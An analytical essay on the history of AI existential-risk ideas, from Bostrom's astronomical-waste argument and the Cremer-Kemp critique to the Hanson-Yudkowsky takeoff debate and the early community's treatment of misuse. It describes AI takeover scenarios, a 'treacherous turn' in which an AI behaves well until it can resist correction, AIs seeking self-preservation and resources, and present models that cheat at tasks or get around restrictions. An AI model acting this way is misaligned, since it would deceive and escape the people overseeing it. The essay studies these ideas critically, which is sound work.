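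Suppose a mature civilisation would produce value *v* each year for *T* years. Reaching that stage *d* years late loses at most *v* × *d*, while raising the probability of reaching it at all by *r* gains *r* × *v* × *T*. The extra safety is therefore worth the delay whenever *r* × *T* is greater than *d*. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if *T* is one billion, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. People can realistically delay technology only by years or decades, and a tiny reduction in risk would make up for that. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should simply try to minimise existential risk.

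Yudkowsky stopped hurrying at about the same time, only because he had come to see the danger as overwhelming. Bostrom's calculation implies that waiting loses little even if the danger is fairly small, provided waiting reduces it.

Later writers have largely forgotten that "astronomical waste" in the title referred to delay. People who use the phrase now usually mean the loss that extinction would cause, according to the entry *Astronomical waste* on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

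Bostrom named the practical rule "maxipok" in the 2002 paper and kept the name in the 2013 one. The rule is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He contrasted it with the more familiar rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Bostrom pointed out that some tiny risk of extinction always remains, so the worst case is the same whatever we do, and anyone who planned for it might as well start partying. He offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb for people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole. Even so, he ranked work on existential risk above "feel-good projects", and that ranking gave little priority to harms people were already suffering.

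People who put safety first could still want AI sooner. In the 2002 paper Bostrom recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect us. He included superintelligence among those to speed up. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that an early superintelligence could advise on policy and help build defences against nanotechnology. Yudkowsky had also argued for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology in 1999 and 2001. A reader could accept everything in *Astronomical Waste* and still want superintelligence soon if they believed it would remove more danger than it created, which is a question about technology rather than ethics.

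### Which conclusions need posthumans?

In the calculation above, *v* appears on both sides and cancels out, so the choice between speed and safety is the same whether the future holds 10³⁸ software minds or ten billion farmers on an Earth much like ours. If the farmers would last a billion years, one percentage point of safety is still worth ten million years of delay. The posthuman population makes the stakes look enormous, but the result depends on the future being very long and on future people counting as much as we do.

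Taken alone, the wish to become posthuman is a reason to hurry. In 2002 about six billion people were alive, and at 150,000 deaths a day about 55 million died each year. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all those deaths, each year of delay would mean 55 million more of them, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 60 million lives on average. Someone who holds the transhumanist hope but cares only about people already alive would therefore accept a delay of up to about thirteen months for that percentage point. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that those who count only existing people have reason to care about speed as well as safety. His own argument put safety far ahead of speed because it also counted people not yet born.

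The claim that existential risk should come before almost everything else depends more on large numbers, but the lives counted need not be posthuman. Bostrom calculated that if Earth can support a billion biological people at any one time and stays habitable for a billion years, 10¹⁶ lives of ordinary length could be lived on Earth alone. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives. Counting software minds throughout the reachable universe, he put the total at 10⁵² lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, he wrote, reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His figures multiply out to ten billion times more than that, but the difference hardly affects his argument.

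A more cautious person might expect eight billion unmodified people to live on Earth for another 100,000 years, and might give each future life only 1% of the weight of a present one. If people live for a century, that is eight trillion future lives, which count as 80 billion. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is still worth 800 million lives, not counting anyone alive today, but cutting it by a millionth of a point is worth only 800. This person would put great effort into reducing a risk of several per cent but would not be impressed by arguments from tiny probabilities.

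Even a forecast of this kind depends heavily on assumptions about population. In the podcast episode *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad discusses whether estimates of how many people will live centuries from now should start from how many people the universe could support or from demographers' ordinary projections. If birth rates stay low, demographers' projections could give a much smaller future population.

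The judgment that extinction would be terrible depends on hardly any of this, because extinction would kill everyone now alive, which is bad enough on nearly any moval view. Bostrom gave several further reasons that don't require adding up happiness. The philosopher Robert Adams saw humanity's future as a vast shared project, including the search for knowledge and a more just society, to which we owe some loyalty. Others may feel that they hold civilisation in trust from their ancestors, or that God would not want us to destroy what He made. Most people would probably vote to prevent extinction if they thought about it carefully. James Lenman has argued that it is largely a matter of indifference when humanity dies out, as long as it is not too soon, but this doesn't conflict with worrying about AI in the next few decades.

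The view that permanent stagnation is one of the worst risks depends most on hope for a posthuman future. If ordinary human life is good enough, then a billion years of it is a splendid outcome, and the main objection is that people without spacecraft would die when the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable. Stagnation is comparable to extinction only if most of the possible value lies beyond ordinary human life.

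### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

The fullest attack on this way of thinking came from two researchers inside the field, Carla Zoe Cremer at Bostrom's own institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that the study of existential risk had grown up around a "techno-utopian approach" with three premises: transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may live then. In its strong form, effects on the far future should decide at least some of our most important choices. Cremer and Kemp objected to building a science of human survival on beliefs that most humans don't share. They did not claim that every author held all three premises, and they wrote elsewhere that they agreed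 with parts of each.

Cremer and Kemp argued that transhumanism is a minority view. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Yet Bostrom's definitions put a nuclear war that kills everyone in the same category as a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp doubted that many people would accept this. A defender can answer that two disasters may belong to one category without being equally bad, and that Bostrom thought stagnation unlikely. But Bostrom did call the failures short of extinction "of comparable seriousness", so the criticism describes his view fairly.

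Total utilitarianism drew a similar complaint. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. Cremer and Kemp objected to treating people as containers for well-being, as if it didn't matter who exists as long as total well-being is high. They cited Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it would cause, not because it would prevent billions of people from being born.

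This helps the defenders, because it shows that someone can reject total utilitarianism and still want to prevent extinction. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that many worldviews lead to much the same priorities as long as they give the future some weight. For example, a cautious person who heavily discounts future lives could still want to protect the eight billion people alive now. Cremer and Kemp agreed that many moral theories should be concerned about extinction, but denied that those theories support strong longtermism or all recommend the same policies. The agreement may be enough for AI, since people with very different ethics can agree to work on the risk if superintelligence has a one in ten chance of killing everyone within decades, though if the chance is one in a billion, only someone who multiplies it by an astronomical number of future lives will care.

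In their discussion of longtermism, Cremer and Kemp criticised multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous future value. They compared it to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises Pascal a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the promise is so large that the calculation still favours handing over the wallet. Cremer and Kemp feared that the same reasoning could justify sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a cosmic future. Bostrom had acknowledged in a note that theories which add up value have unsolved problems with extremely small probabilities. People who work on AI usually reply that the probability of disaster is not small. Cremer and Kemp thought this avoided the problem. The reply does leave the theoretical problem unsolved, but it is a good reason to work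 on AI if the probability is right. Cremer and Kemp also doubted the probability, since the estimates rested on speculation about machines nobody had built.

Cremer and Kemp argued that the approach had set a trap for itself. If stopping technology is an existential catastrophe and developing it brings terrible dangers, the only course left is to develop it carefully. They saw no convincing proof that humanity needs new technology to protect itself from asteroids and volcanoes. They also thought researchers gave up on bans too easily, and mentioned the 1976 treaty against using weather modification in war, which seems to have curtailed research on the technology.

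In a footnote, they observed that researchers who study existential risk are often willing to stop dangerous experiments in biology, such as those that make a virus more contagious, but are reluctant to stop AI. They suggested that the difference might come from desire, since AI is central to the techno-utopian future and dangerous viruses are not. If they are right, the community's origins affected which remedies it considered, even where its estimate of the danger was sound. But commercial incentives could also explain the difference. Bostrom had argued in 2002 that it is probably impossible to prevent a technology with large commercial potential, especially if building it takes no rare materials or large factories. AI had that potential and experiments on deadly viruses did not, so a person with no transhumanist hopes might also have expected a ban on AI to fail. The observation in the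 footnote is consistent with both explanations.

Other defenders accept that the field is unrepresentative but deny that this is a fault. They argue that each moral view may do best if its followers concentrate on what matters most to them. Total utilitarians care far more than others about the distant future, so they naturally fill a small field devoted to it, while other people run hospitals, churches and trade unions. Defenders add that majorities have a poor moral record. A few centuries ago, most people held views about women, animals and other races that almost nobody in the field would now defend, and reformers such as Bentham and Mill were a minority. Cremer and Kemp had already conceded that a view's popularity doesn't show whether it is true.

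The defence works better for research than for policy. A philosopher can spend a career on the far future without taking anything from anyone else, but some of the measures these researchers discussed would affect people who never accepted the premises. One example was constant surveillance of everyone on Earth to stop people from building doomsday weapons. Cremer and Kemp wanted citizens' assemblies and a wider range of researchers to judge such proposals. Defenders replied that in a democracy such a policy would have to get past many other interests anyway. Bostrom also warned that a system able to monitor the whole world could itself produce a permanent totalitarian regime.

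Democracy has its own difficulty here, because people who do not yet exist can't vote. A commenter on *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), the post in which Cremer announced the paper, complained that the paper said nothing about this. The commenter also thought the paper asserted more than it argued and dismissed differential development without presenting the case for it. Cremer wrote in the post that some senior scholars had tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending the field's funders. Several grant-makers replied in the comments that they would not hold such criticism against anyone.

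*Democratising Risk*, republished as a book chapter (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), still described the techno-utopian approach as dominant. It also still recommended separating two kinds of work, with some researchers studying what might cause a global catastrophe or human extinction and others debating which futures are worth having. People who disagree about posthumans could then work together on survival. Technological stagnation would no longer count as a danger, but misaligned AI still would, because an AI that kills everyone is an extinction risk under any definition.

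Cremer and Kemp would not class an unending dictatorship with extinction, because its subjects would survive. Bostrom could group the two only because he cared about lost potential as well as lost lives. Cremer and Kemp would leave such a dictatorship to the debate about good and bad societies, where they suggest starting with the dystopias that most moral theories would reject.

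## Why did the goals of a single superintelligence become the main problem?

Although Bostrom counted a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, the early safety community worked far more on an AI's goals than on a dictator's. Its reason was a forecast about how AI would develop, which combines four premises:

1. An AI's intelligence can grow suddenly, from below the human level to far above it.
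2. The first AI to grow like this will be able to overpower everyone else.
3. High intelligence does not bring good goals.
4. Most goals are fatal to people if a superintelligence pursues them without limit.

If all four are true, the outcome depends on one machine's goal, and that goal will be fatal unless someone has worked out beforehand how to give the machine a better one. Laws, elections and rival companies can't correct a bad goal afterwards.

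Yudkowsky made his fullest early case for this in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's edited volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). While drafting it, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he could find no major works on the subject to cite. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) later made the argument at book length.

### Sudden growth

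The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the extropians. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues traced it to 1965 in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. That year I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, proposed that machines would one day make themselves smarter. Burden (2023) describes most thought about human-level AI before 2000 as extremely speculative. Transhumanists kept Good's idea alive in those years, and Yudkowsky tried to explain why machine intelligence might grow suddenly.

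He compared it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction dies away if *k*, the average number of further splittings that each one causes, is below 1. The physicists added uranium and graphite layer by layer, and after the 57th layer *k* could reach 1.0006. The neutron intensity then doubled every two minutes for the 28 minutes that Fermi let the reactor run, growing about 16,000-fold.

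The same arithmetic applies to an AI that improves itself. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9994 more, one improvement sets off about 1,700 in total before the process stops. If each leads to 1.0006 more, the process may never stop. Researchers could therefore make steady progress for years, with little to show for it, and then see an enormous leap. Yudkowsky thought something similar had happened in evolution, because human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, but humans can build far more complex things, such as skyscrapers.

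These comparisons show that a leap is possible, but they don't show that AI's *k* would be above 1. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set out what the answer depends on. The speed at which intelligence grows is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve:

growth in intelligence = effort ÷ difficulty

If the AI does the work of improving itself, the effort rises in proportion to its intelligence. If the difficulty of improvement stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially, and each doubling takes as long as the last. If the difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, the AI improves at a steady pace, with no explosion. If the difficulty instead halves each time intelligence doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Nobody had measured the difficulty, and most of the later disagreement was about it.

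Yudkowsky assumed large leaps partly because he thought them likely and partly out of caution. He reasoned that preparing for a leap would do no harm if AI grew slowly, while a plan for slow growth would fail completely if there was a leap. This reasoning is sensible for someone designing an AI's goals, but less so for someone choosing which dangers to work on. If AI grows slowly, people will have years to use powerful but not yet superhuman systems against one another, and preparing for a leap does little to help with that.

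### One winner

Yudkowsky called the advantage of being first the "first-mover effect". Humans were the first animals on Earth to cross the threshold to technology, and chimpanzees, though close behind in evolutionary terms, got none of it. He thought a small lead in AI might matter just as much. Because transistors work so much faster than neurons, he saw no physical obstacle to a mind that ran a million times faster than a human one and did a year's thinking in 31 seconds.

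A fast mind still needs some way to act on the world. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that worked out how proteins fold, ordered proteins by email from commercial laboratories, and used them to build the first molecular machines, perhaps within a week. In his scenario, the AI could then use the nanotechnology Drexler had proposed to rearrange the solar system before anyone had time to respond.

Of the four premises, this one owes most to transhumanist debate. The extropians had spent years discussing what would happen if one group got nanotechnology first, and Yudkowsky put an AI in that group's place. Anyone who doubted that molecular machines were possible would need another explanation of how a computer program could defeat the world's armies. Bostrom made the premise more general in *Superintelligence* by asking whether one project could get a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough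 to dominate the world completely, by whatever means. He thought this likely if AI went from human level to superintelligence within days, and much less likely if the change took decades, because rivals would have time to catch up.

The prospect of a single winner also made the problem look manageable for a small charity. If the first superintelligence determined everything that followed, one team would have to get that system's goals right only once. Yudkowsky distinguished plans that need everyone to cooperate, plans that need most people to, and plans that one determined group can carry out alone. He thought raising a hundred million dollars would be far easier than winning a global political change. He didn't expect regulation to stop everyone else, since laptops soon match the power of earlier supercomputers, and computer chips, the raw material for AI, were already in people's watches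 and dishwashers.

### Clever machines with bad goals

The claim that intelligence doesn't bring good goals doesn't depend on transhumanism. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that people cannot work out what to want by reason alone. Bostrom made a similar point to Yudkowsky in 1998, and in *Superintelligence* he called it the "orthogonality thesis", the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It is the easiest of the four premises to accept. When Yudkowsky later challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which steps of the argument he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", although he found the rest of the wording too full of jargon to judge.

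The claim that most goals are fatal is less obvious. Yudkowsky argued, in the list he sent to Caplan, that an AI that makes paperclips could hurt you without hating you, because it could use your atoms to make more paperclips. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AIs with very different goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, and Bostrom developed this argument in his book. An AI can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, becomes more intelligent, gets more resources and keeps the same goal.

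Bostrom argued that even an AI with a modest goal, such as making exactly a million paperclips, might go on using up resources to check its count, because it could never be completely certain it had counted correctly. This follows if the AI always tries to make success as likely as possible, but does not clearly follow if it stops once success is likely enough. His conclusion therefore depends on how the AI makes decisions as well as on its goals.

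The 2008 chapter contains an example of how even competent engineers might fail to notice and correct a bad goal. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that programmers train a simple system to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and movements, and build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotion. Yudkowsky compared this to a story, possibly untrue, about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network did well on photographs not used in its training but failed the Pentagon's tests, because all the researchers' pictures of tanks came from cloudy days and it had learned to recognise the weather. A system trained on smiling people might likewise respond to a tiny picture of a smiley face. It could get smiles only by pleasing people while it was weak, but might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces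 once it was powerful enough.

Hibbard objected that this machine would be brilliant at everything except recognising happiness, where it would be absurdly stupid. He added that in his design, people would keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness by showing whether they agreed with it. Yudkowsky replied that the machine might understand perfectly well what its makers had meant and still not do it, because it would act on the code they had written. He thought correction would work only until the AI was clever enough to resist. Bostrom added in *Superintelligence* that an AI with bad goals might deliberately behave well until then, and he called the switch to bad behaviour the "treacherous turn". In that case, engineers would learn very little from a good test result.

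This gave Yudkowsky a reason to worry less about villains. In the 2006 draft, he wrote that few people would knowingly press a button that destroyed the world, but many might press it if they were confident it did something else. In late 2008 he complained that people kept asking him about Islamic terrorists building an AI and would not try to understand how a well-meaning project could go wrong. His argument is strongest for extinction, which hardly anyone wants, and much weaker for tyranny, since many people have wanted to rule others and some have succeeded.

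### "The hard part"

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, written in 2004, Yudkowsky had already explained why he thought the designers' intentions could wait. He divided the work on Friendly AI into three problems:

- **Keeping a goal fixed while the AI rewrites itself.** He considered this relatively straightforward in theory.
- **Choosing something nice for the AI to do.** He ranked this in the middle for difficulty. His own suggestion was that it should do what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and thought faster.
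- **Finding a kind of goal that doesn't automatically wipe out the human species.** "This is the hard part," he wrote.

If programmers rewarded an AI whenever it pleased its users, it could fill the solar system with computer memory to store an ever larger reward. If nobody knew how to prevent this, the outcome would be the same whether the programmers were saints or criminals. Yudkowsky compared people who argued about what a superintelligence should do to revolutionaries who sit in cafés all day writing a constitution. He admitted that most successful revolutions go on to wreak havoc. But fewer groups get the chance to fail in that way, because they have to win first.

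A small model with invented figures shows how much follows from this. Let *a* be the chance that builders can give an AI the goals they intend, and let *b* be the chance that those intentions are bad. The chance of misalignment is then 1 − *a*. Misuse requires both bad intentions and an AI that carries them out, so the chance of misuse is *a* × *b*. If the builders are as likely to have bad intentions as not, *b* is 0.5.

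| Chance that builders can set the AI's goals (*a*) | Cost of misalignment (1 − *a*) | Cost of misuse (*a* × *b*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Two people can therefore be equally suspicious of the builders but have opposite priorities because they disagree about the engineering. Misuse becomes the greater danger when *a* is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + *b*), which is two-thirds with these figures. Even if all the builders were certain to have bad intentions, misalignment would be the greater danger until *a* reached one half.

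The model also shows which work reduces the risk most. The total risk is 1 − *a*(1 − *b*). Adding one percentage point to *a* reduces it by half a point, whether *a* is 0.05 or 0.9. Taking one point off *b* reduces it by only a twentieth of a point when *a* is 0.05, but by nine-tenths of a point when *a* is 0.9. Teaching builders to control their AI helps less the more likely they are to mean harm. If the two kinds of work are equally easy, people should switch from the AI's goals to the builders' intentions when *a* falls below one half, which is after misuse becomes the greater danger.

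This comparison rests on the strong assumptions that a single AI decides the future permanently, that every failure is total and equally bad, and that malicious builders are as likely as well-meaning ones to get the AI to do what they want. If a dictatorship would be a tenth as bad as extinction, the 0.45 in the table falls to 0.045 and misalignment is again the greater danger. If reckless people are also more likely to be malicious, the two probabilities are not independent, and multiplying them gives the wrong result.

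The model also leaves out every AI short of superintelligence. In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) defended concentrating on the most powerful minds on the grounds that they have larger effects, so more is at stake. But a terrorist could do great harm with a weaker system that follows instructions only most of the time, so people could misuse AI long before anyone learns how to make it obey reliably.

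### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson also expected machines to transform the world, but he rejected the idea of a single winner. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and MIRI published their posts as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI's sudden leap in ability.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company that planned to improve its tools in secret, use them to make better ones, and repeat this until it could take over the world. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart argued in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. A few years later the team had lost most of its funding and broken up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come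 from a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's inventions had hardly improved their inventors' brains, whereas an AI could redesign its own.

Yudkowsky gave an example of how much difference this could make. Suppose computer chips double in speed every eighteen months, and the engineers who design them are uploads running on those same chips. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the second takes nine months and the third four and a half. Chips would then reach the physical limit on their speed within three years. He said this wasn't a realistic forecast. Hanson replied that anyone can get explosive growth by choosing two things that speed each other up and leaving everything else out. In real economies, dozens of factors affect one another, some give diminishing returns, and the result is usually ordinary exponential growth. He estimated that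 Yudkowsky's scenario needed about sixty doublings in roughly a week, or one every three hours.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about where an AI's ability would come from. Hanson thought most of it would come from "content", a huge store of knowledge and skills that many developers could build up and share. Yudkowsky expected more from "architecture", the basic design, in which a few deep insights might put one team far ahead. Hanson calculated that even twenty insights, each doubling an AI's power, would make it only a million times more powerful, which he thought was nowhere near enough.

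Hanson thought the world economy might come to double every week or month, after a transition lasting several years, but he didn't believe that one project could do this alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as expecting a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, which is true only by comparison with Yudkowsky.

Hanson pictured many competing projects, which changed which risks mattered. He distinguished "project friendliness", how the winners of a race would treat the losers, from "product friendliness", whether the machines would obey their makers. He wanted developers to buy shares in one another, so that everyone would gain no matter who won, and to carry insurance against the harm their machines might do. He thought some developers might wrongly believe their machines were under control, and he saw a possible case for regulation.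 But he expected property law to protect people in a world full of AIs, because the AIs would need the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

When asked which kind of friendliness concerned him, Yudkowsky chose that of the machines "without the tiniest trace of hesitation". He did not think many AIs would be much safer than one, because they could agree to exclude slow and unproductive humans from their legal system while keeping it for themselves. Hanson thought this would be very hard to do without destroying the system. The history of European settlement supports Yudkowsky here, since settlers often enforced strict property rights among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. If he was right, the AIs' goals still matter when there are many of them, and the argument does not depend on a single AI winning. With many AIs, though, the law and who owns the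 machines would matter too, because there would be time to change both.

Hanson also asked why developers couldn't test AIs as these approached human level, and slow down if necessary. Yudkowsky repeated that a weak AI's behaviour was no guide to how it would behave once it was strong. He wanted a mathematical theory for building an AI that would keep the same goals through a billion changes to its own code. He accepted that there was more to the problem than mathematics, but called the mathematics "the only impossible part". That was a good reason for a few gifted mathematicians to work on it, but not for everyone else to ignore the other difficult parts.

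Hanson and Yudkowsky also wanted somewhat different futures. Hanson expected values to keep changing, as they always had, and did not mind that uploads with plenty of recent copies might be only mildly upset at dying. Yudkowsky thought that a future in which hardly anyone shared our values might contain nothing we would recognise as good, and that almost any risk was worth taking to prevent this. A transhumanist could hold either view, but only Yudkowsky's made it urgent to set an AI's values in advance.

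### The premises in late 2026

AI has improved extremely fast, but over years, as companies spent more on chips and data. No obscure system has come to dominate the world within a week. AI now does a growing share of the research that produces its successors, which is a version of the feedback loop Good described, though people still take part in it. As in Bostrom's equation, whether the loop will speed up sharply depends on how quickly further improvements get harder.

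Hanson's doubts about a single winner have held up better. Several companies have systems of similar ability, and rivals often catch up within months. But if AI research becomes much faster, a lead of a few months could matter far more than it does now.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw how developers would build powerful AI. In 2008 Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design, and he admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense knowledge by hand. In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky compared early researchers' faith in neural networks to alchemy. The strongest systems are now neural networks trained on vast amounts of human writing. Hanson was still right that AI would have to inherit an enormous stock of human knowledge, and people did build powerful AI without understanding how it works, as Yudkowsky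 feared.

That inheritance has made one of the old examples look dated. A current model asked how to make people happy will not suggest microscopic smiley faces. It usually understands what people mean, which removes one source of failure. But Yudkowsky's worry was that an AI could understand and not care, and models do sometimes cheat at a task or get around a restriction that they can describe accurately. Because nobody has built a superintelligence, nobody has tested whether most goals would be fatal in one.

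So for everyday requests, *a* is far above the 0.05 that made misuse look negligible, though it could still be that low for a superintelligence. Today's systems follow instructions well enough to be useful to criminals and governments, whatever goals a later system has.

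## What did the early community say about misuse and the concentration of power?

The early safety community wrote about both misuse and the concentration of power, although critics sometimes say it ignored them. Bostrom included both in his 2002 catalogue of existential risks, and subscribers to Yudkowsky's SL4 mailing list argued for three weeks in May 2003 about who would control the first powerful AI. But the community put very little work into preventing either danger, and Yudkowsky gave reasons for leaving them aside.

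### Bostrom's ranking

Bostrom ordered his eleven "bangs", or sudden extinctions, roughly from the most likely to the least:

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear war
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are all living
4. A badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered disease
6. An accident with nanotechnology
7. Something unforeseen
8. A physics experiment that goes wrong
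9. A natural disease
10. An asteroid or comet
11. Runaway global warming

He offered the order tentatively, as a basis for discussion, but three of his first five dangers are weapons that people might use against one another. He put nanotechnology at the top because he thought a malicious person could release tiny self-copying robots that ate living things, and that such robots would be much easier to build than a defence against them. Two rival states with the technology would each have a strong reason to strike first. He put accidents with nanotechnology sixth because careful engineers could prevent them, for instance by making the robots depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature.

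Bostrom reversed this order for AI. The only AI disaster among the bangs is an accident, in which someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator. He did imagine a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" making a doomsday virus, but without using AI. Treating nanotechnology and AI differently makes sense if engineers know how to make nanotechnology safe but nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, because malice becomes the main danger only once people can avoid accidents.

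Bostrom discusses the concentration of power further down the paper, among the "shrieks", his name for narrow and disappointing posthuman futures. One shriek is a repressive world government. He wrote that a small group could form one if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. If the superintelligence arose suddenly and could take over the world, the future might reflect only the "idiosyncratic values" of its owners or designers. He thought the shrieks had substantial probability and wanted people to plan for them.

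In 2002 the community's main text on existential risk described in one short paragraph how a few people could use AI to take over the world. Bostrom gave this outcome no separate probability, and he did not discuss in that paragraph who these people might be or how anyone could stop them.

### Keeping the government out

Laws and governments are ordinarily responsible for stopping a small group from seizing power, but in 1999 Yudkowsky saw governments mainly as an obstacle. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he advised his supporters to oppose any attempt to regulate AI, and to evade the rules if they passed. He suggested keeping copies of the project's work in several countries so that the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. If a government banned AI altogether, the programmers might have to go underground and send in their code anonymously and encrypted. He had already dropped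 a plan to run the AI on computers across the internet, mainly because it would have attracted public or government opposition.

He was then still racing to build superintelligence before anyone built nanotechnological weapons, so any delay seemed to him purely harmful. After the Singularity Institute opened, he added a note calling much of the plan obsolete. He listed technical and organisational changes, but no change in his attitude to regulation.

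By June 2001 Yudkowsky accepted that AI could destroy humanity, but he still opposed regulating it. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he argued that the cleverest researchers would build AI first and were the most likely to make it friendly. He expected a committee to impose whatever sounded plausible to it, probably unbreakable rules, which he didn't believe would work. The committee could do good only if one of the leading projects was less competent than it was, and it would interfere with all the others. He also thought a court couldn't tell whether a developer had obeyed. He compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write well-organised code, since people who don't understand the idea will produce something that only looks right. He also objected on ethical grounds that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" was a poor principle for running a society.

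Yudkowsky was even more dismissive of a ban. The computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in *Wired* magazine in 2000 that "we" should give up the most dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed, and suggested that Joy's supporters first get the world to give up nuclear weapons, as a test. He argued that a ban would leave AI to rogue states and fringe groups, who would care less about safety. He instead recommended "selective support", which meant choosing the technology you like and helping it to arrive first. One advantage was that its supporters could do some good without first winning political power.

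His point about the courts is strong, because it is still hard to show that an AI has the goals its makers intended. His trust in the brightest researchers is harder to defend, because it assumes that the cleverest team will win, and he admitted that money might matter more than intelligence. In that case, he wrote, humanity's safety would depend on how widely AI researchers accepted a sound theory of friendliness. He did not consider that funders might have their own purposes.

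Yudkowsky expected the AI itself to deal with misuse. A Friendly AI working on nanotechnology would gladly design defences but refuse to design weapons. One working for the advertising company DoubleClick might refuse to target people with cigarette advertisements. He argued that nobody can make a tool impossible to misuse, because a tool has no understanding of its purpose. He gave a similar answer to the worry that only the rich would benefit from the Singularity, saying that a Friendly superintelligence wouldn't care how many "green pieces of paper" anyone owned. AI companies now train their models to refuse some harmful requests, which is a modest version of his idea. But the company decides what its model will refuse, so these refusals offer little protection against the company itself.

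### Hibbard's critique

Bill Hibbard, the computer scientist who had proposed training AIs to value human happiness, thought AI's owners were the main problem. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (9 May 2003), he made four objections to the advice that the Singularity Institute (SIAI) had published for AI developers.

Hibbard's first objection was that the institute had left out politics. He argued that the Singularity would upset every existing relation of power, and that people who were already rich and powerful would try to steer it to protect themselves. The researchers might mean well, but they would not choose the AI's goals. Hibbard expected the strongest AIs to run on $5 billion computers belonging to companies and governments, while the researchers had $5,000 machines on their desks. Companies would give their AIs the goal of making profits, and governments would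 give theirs the goal of political and military power. An idealist who made the crucial discovery could not keep it from them, because it might already be public, an employer might own it, or the government might seize it and forbid publication, as Hibbard said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s.

Hibbard concluded that only a strong public movement, working through elected governments, could force these organisations to build AIs that served everyone. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules, much as governments already regulated cars, household chemicals and pollution.

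In his second and third objections, he argued that these organisations could exploit gaps in the institute's theory. The institute advised developers to build AIs that could recognise "good" influences on their goals and correct "mistaken" ones, but it did not define those words rigorously, so a company could define them to suit itself. The institute's full definition of friendliness required the AI to understand most human beings well enough to find what their values had in common, which only a superintelligence could do. Until one existed, programmers who answered to their employers would have to supply the AI's values. His fourth objection, a technical one, was that the institute relied too much on a theory of reasoning from probabilities and too little on learning from experience and reward.

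Hibbard was right about who would own the strongest AIs, which now run on computers that cost billions of dollars and belong to a few large companies. He also predicted, before chatbots were good enough to confide in, that the dangerous systems would be those that could form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people.

### "There is nothing to fight over"

Yudkowsky replied within a day. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the problem was people doing it by accident. He dismissed the struggle over whose values the AI would have, writing, "There is nothing to fight over." He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could just as easily give it values that fairly represented the whole species and could improve over time. If the builders committed to that, nobody would have a conflict of interest with them. People who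 tried to build an AI devoted to profit or conquest would only show that they didn't understand the problem, and because their AI would kill them along with everyone else, they would be fighting over "who gets to commit suicide".

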